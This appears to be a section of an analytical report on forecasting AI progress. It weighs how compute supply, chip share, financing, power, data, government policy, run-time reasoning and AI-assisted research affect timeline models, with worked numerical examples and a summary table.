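A forecast can change by years depending on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, reaching it takes 3.7 years. If compute growth drops to twofold and algorithms keep their pace, it takes 5.1 years. If algorithms slow down in proportion to compute, it takes 7.4 years.

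### Limits on compute

According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the supply of computing power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. In October 2026, it reported that the new computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some of the data suggested a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may have been a lull between generations of chips.

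Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if they last longer, use several data centres or take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon after that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

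If a leading company's compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten and a half months, according to the equation from Whitfill and colleagues. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

Sustaining fourfold growth would become extremely expensive once the leading companies had most of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that annual spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of what the world produces today. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.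 Once that happens, companies have to use reserves or raise money from investors and lenders, who can lose confidence.

Electricity is another constraint. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI says the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. Advanced AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and three companies make almost all of it.

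These limits overlap, so a forecaster should not add a separate delay for each one. If a company cannot get electricity for more chips, a shortage of memory may not slow it down any further. AI timeline models usually represent all of these limits with one projection of compute. This is reasonable if the modellers have thought about the tightest limit, but the projection doesn't show which limit they had in mind.

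### Data and government action

We can roughly estimate the effect of a data shortage with the corrected form of Hoffmann's scaling law. The earlier hypothetical model has 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens. If its developer could find no more useful text, making the model infinitely large would remove the 0.037 of loss due to its limited size, but not the 0.032 due to limited data. Unlimited compute would therefore cut the reducible loss by about 54%, roughly as much as 100 times more compute would with enough data to match. Companies can respond by reusing text, generating new text with AI or training by trial and error, but the formula doesn't measure how well those substitutes work.

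Governments could slow AI development by restricting large training runs or chip sales. They could also speed it up, for example by issuing permits for power plants faster. The AI Futures Project used to imply that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but it now states that they assume none.

Assuming that nobody slows development makes a forecast clearer, but anyone who wants a real-world date has to add policy back in. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, so the median date moves past 2030 even though the technical forecast has not changed. The assumption also makes the forecast harder to score, because if governments intervene and the milestone arrives late, we won't know when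 it would have arrived otherwise.

The AI Futures Model can simulate a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development. But growth in compute is little help in predicting whether governments will adopt such a policy, and forecasters have few similar cases to learn from.

### Reasoning at run time

AI companies have also improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. This uses compute at run time, which a measure of training compute leaves out. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on a broad index of AI tests. Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute for each one, but the comparison shows how much run-time reasoning can differ between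 systems with similar abilities.

Run-time reasoning has made AI progress faster than growth in training compute alone would suggest. The compute figures that Whitfill and colleagues used exclude it, but the time horizons reflect its effects because METR lets reasoning models reason during its tests. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons therefore assumes that gains from reasoning will continue at the past rate. They may not, because answering users' questions takes up chips that a company could use for training and experiments.

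### AI that does AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as a path to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In late 2026, Google DeepMind made statements that seem to support both views.

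Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the interview alongside figures from the October report. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

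AI could speed up research projects without raising the overall pace of progress. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it three times as fast. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 80% of the original time, a speedup of 1.25×. If new ideas also become harder to find, that speedup might only keep the overall pace from falling.

The interview also came later, after Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But the faster releases are weak evidence that AI research assistance caused the gains, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. We think the October finding is the better evidence, because it came from a formal assessment of the whole research process, whereas "a major factor" could describe an effect of almost any size.

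The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI help made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If they are right, research labour had been limiting progress, contrary to the main assumption in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. That model is more plausible if Tadepalli is right that growth in experimental compute explains about half of the acceleration.

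Theoretical models of this feedback can have the reverse problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour in AI research, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops the acceleration. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculate depend on that limit.

### Which forces respond to compute

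High oil prices, caused partly by scarcity, eventually paid for new extraction methods that Hubbert's curve did not allow for. Most of the forces that affect AI progress are also at least partly responses to the growth of compute.

| Force | Likely effect on progress | Do current models include it? | Is it a response to growing compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output, power and memory | Slower | Usually, within one projection of compute | Partly: demand causes shortages, and high prices encourage new supply |
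| Leading companies' share of chips | Faster until the share runs out | Davidson's model limits the share used by the largest training run | Yes: successful AI products pay for more chips |
| Financing | Either | Davidson's model includes a guess about when investors "wake up" | Yes: investors react to what larger models can do |
| Training data | Slower | The AI Futures Model has no separate input for it | Yes: larger training runs need more data |
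| Methods that work best at large scale | Slower if compute growth slows | Not in the usual definition of effective compute | Partly: companies choose methods to suit their compute |
| Government action | Mostly slower | The AI Futures forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns | Partly: more capable AI gives governments more reason to act |
| Reasoning at run time | Faster | Mostly through measured capability | Partly: it needs a large supply of chips |
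| AI doing AI research | Faster | Yes, in Davidson's, Kwa's and the AI Futures models | Yes: more compute makes AI better at research |

By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Higher prices slow down other developers immediately. They also reward companies for finding more efficient algorithms, which can happen within months, and for building chip factories and power plants, which takes years. As with American oil, the timing of the new supply is hard to predict.

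The AI Futures Model leaves out data shortages and government restrictions, which could slow AI progress. It also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could speed up the growth of compute, so its dates aren't necessarily too early.

A forecaster also cannot assume that the omitted forces will roughly cancel out. If an AI visibly doubled the speed of research, investors would probably offer more money and governments would have a stronger reason to intervene. The forecast date would be too late if the money arrived within months and the new rules took years, and too early if the rules came first by a similar margin.
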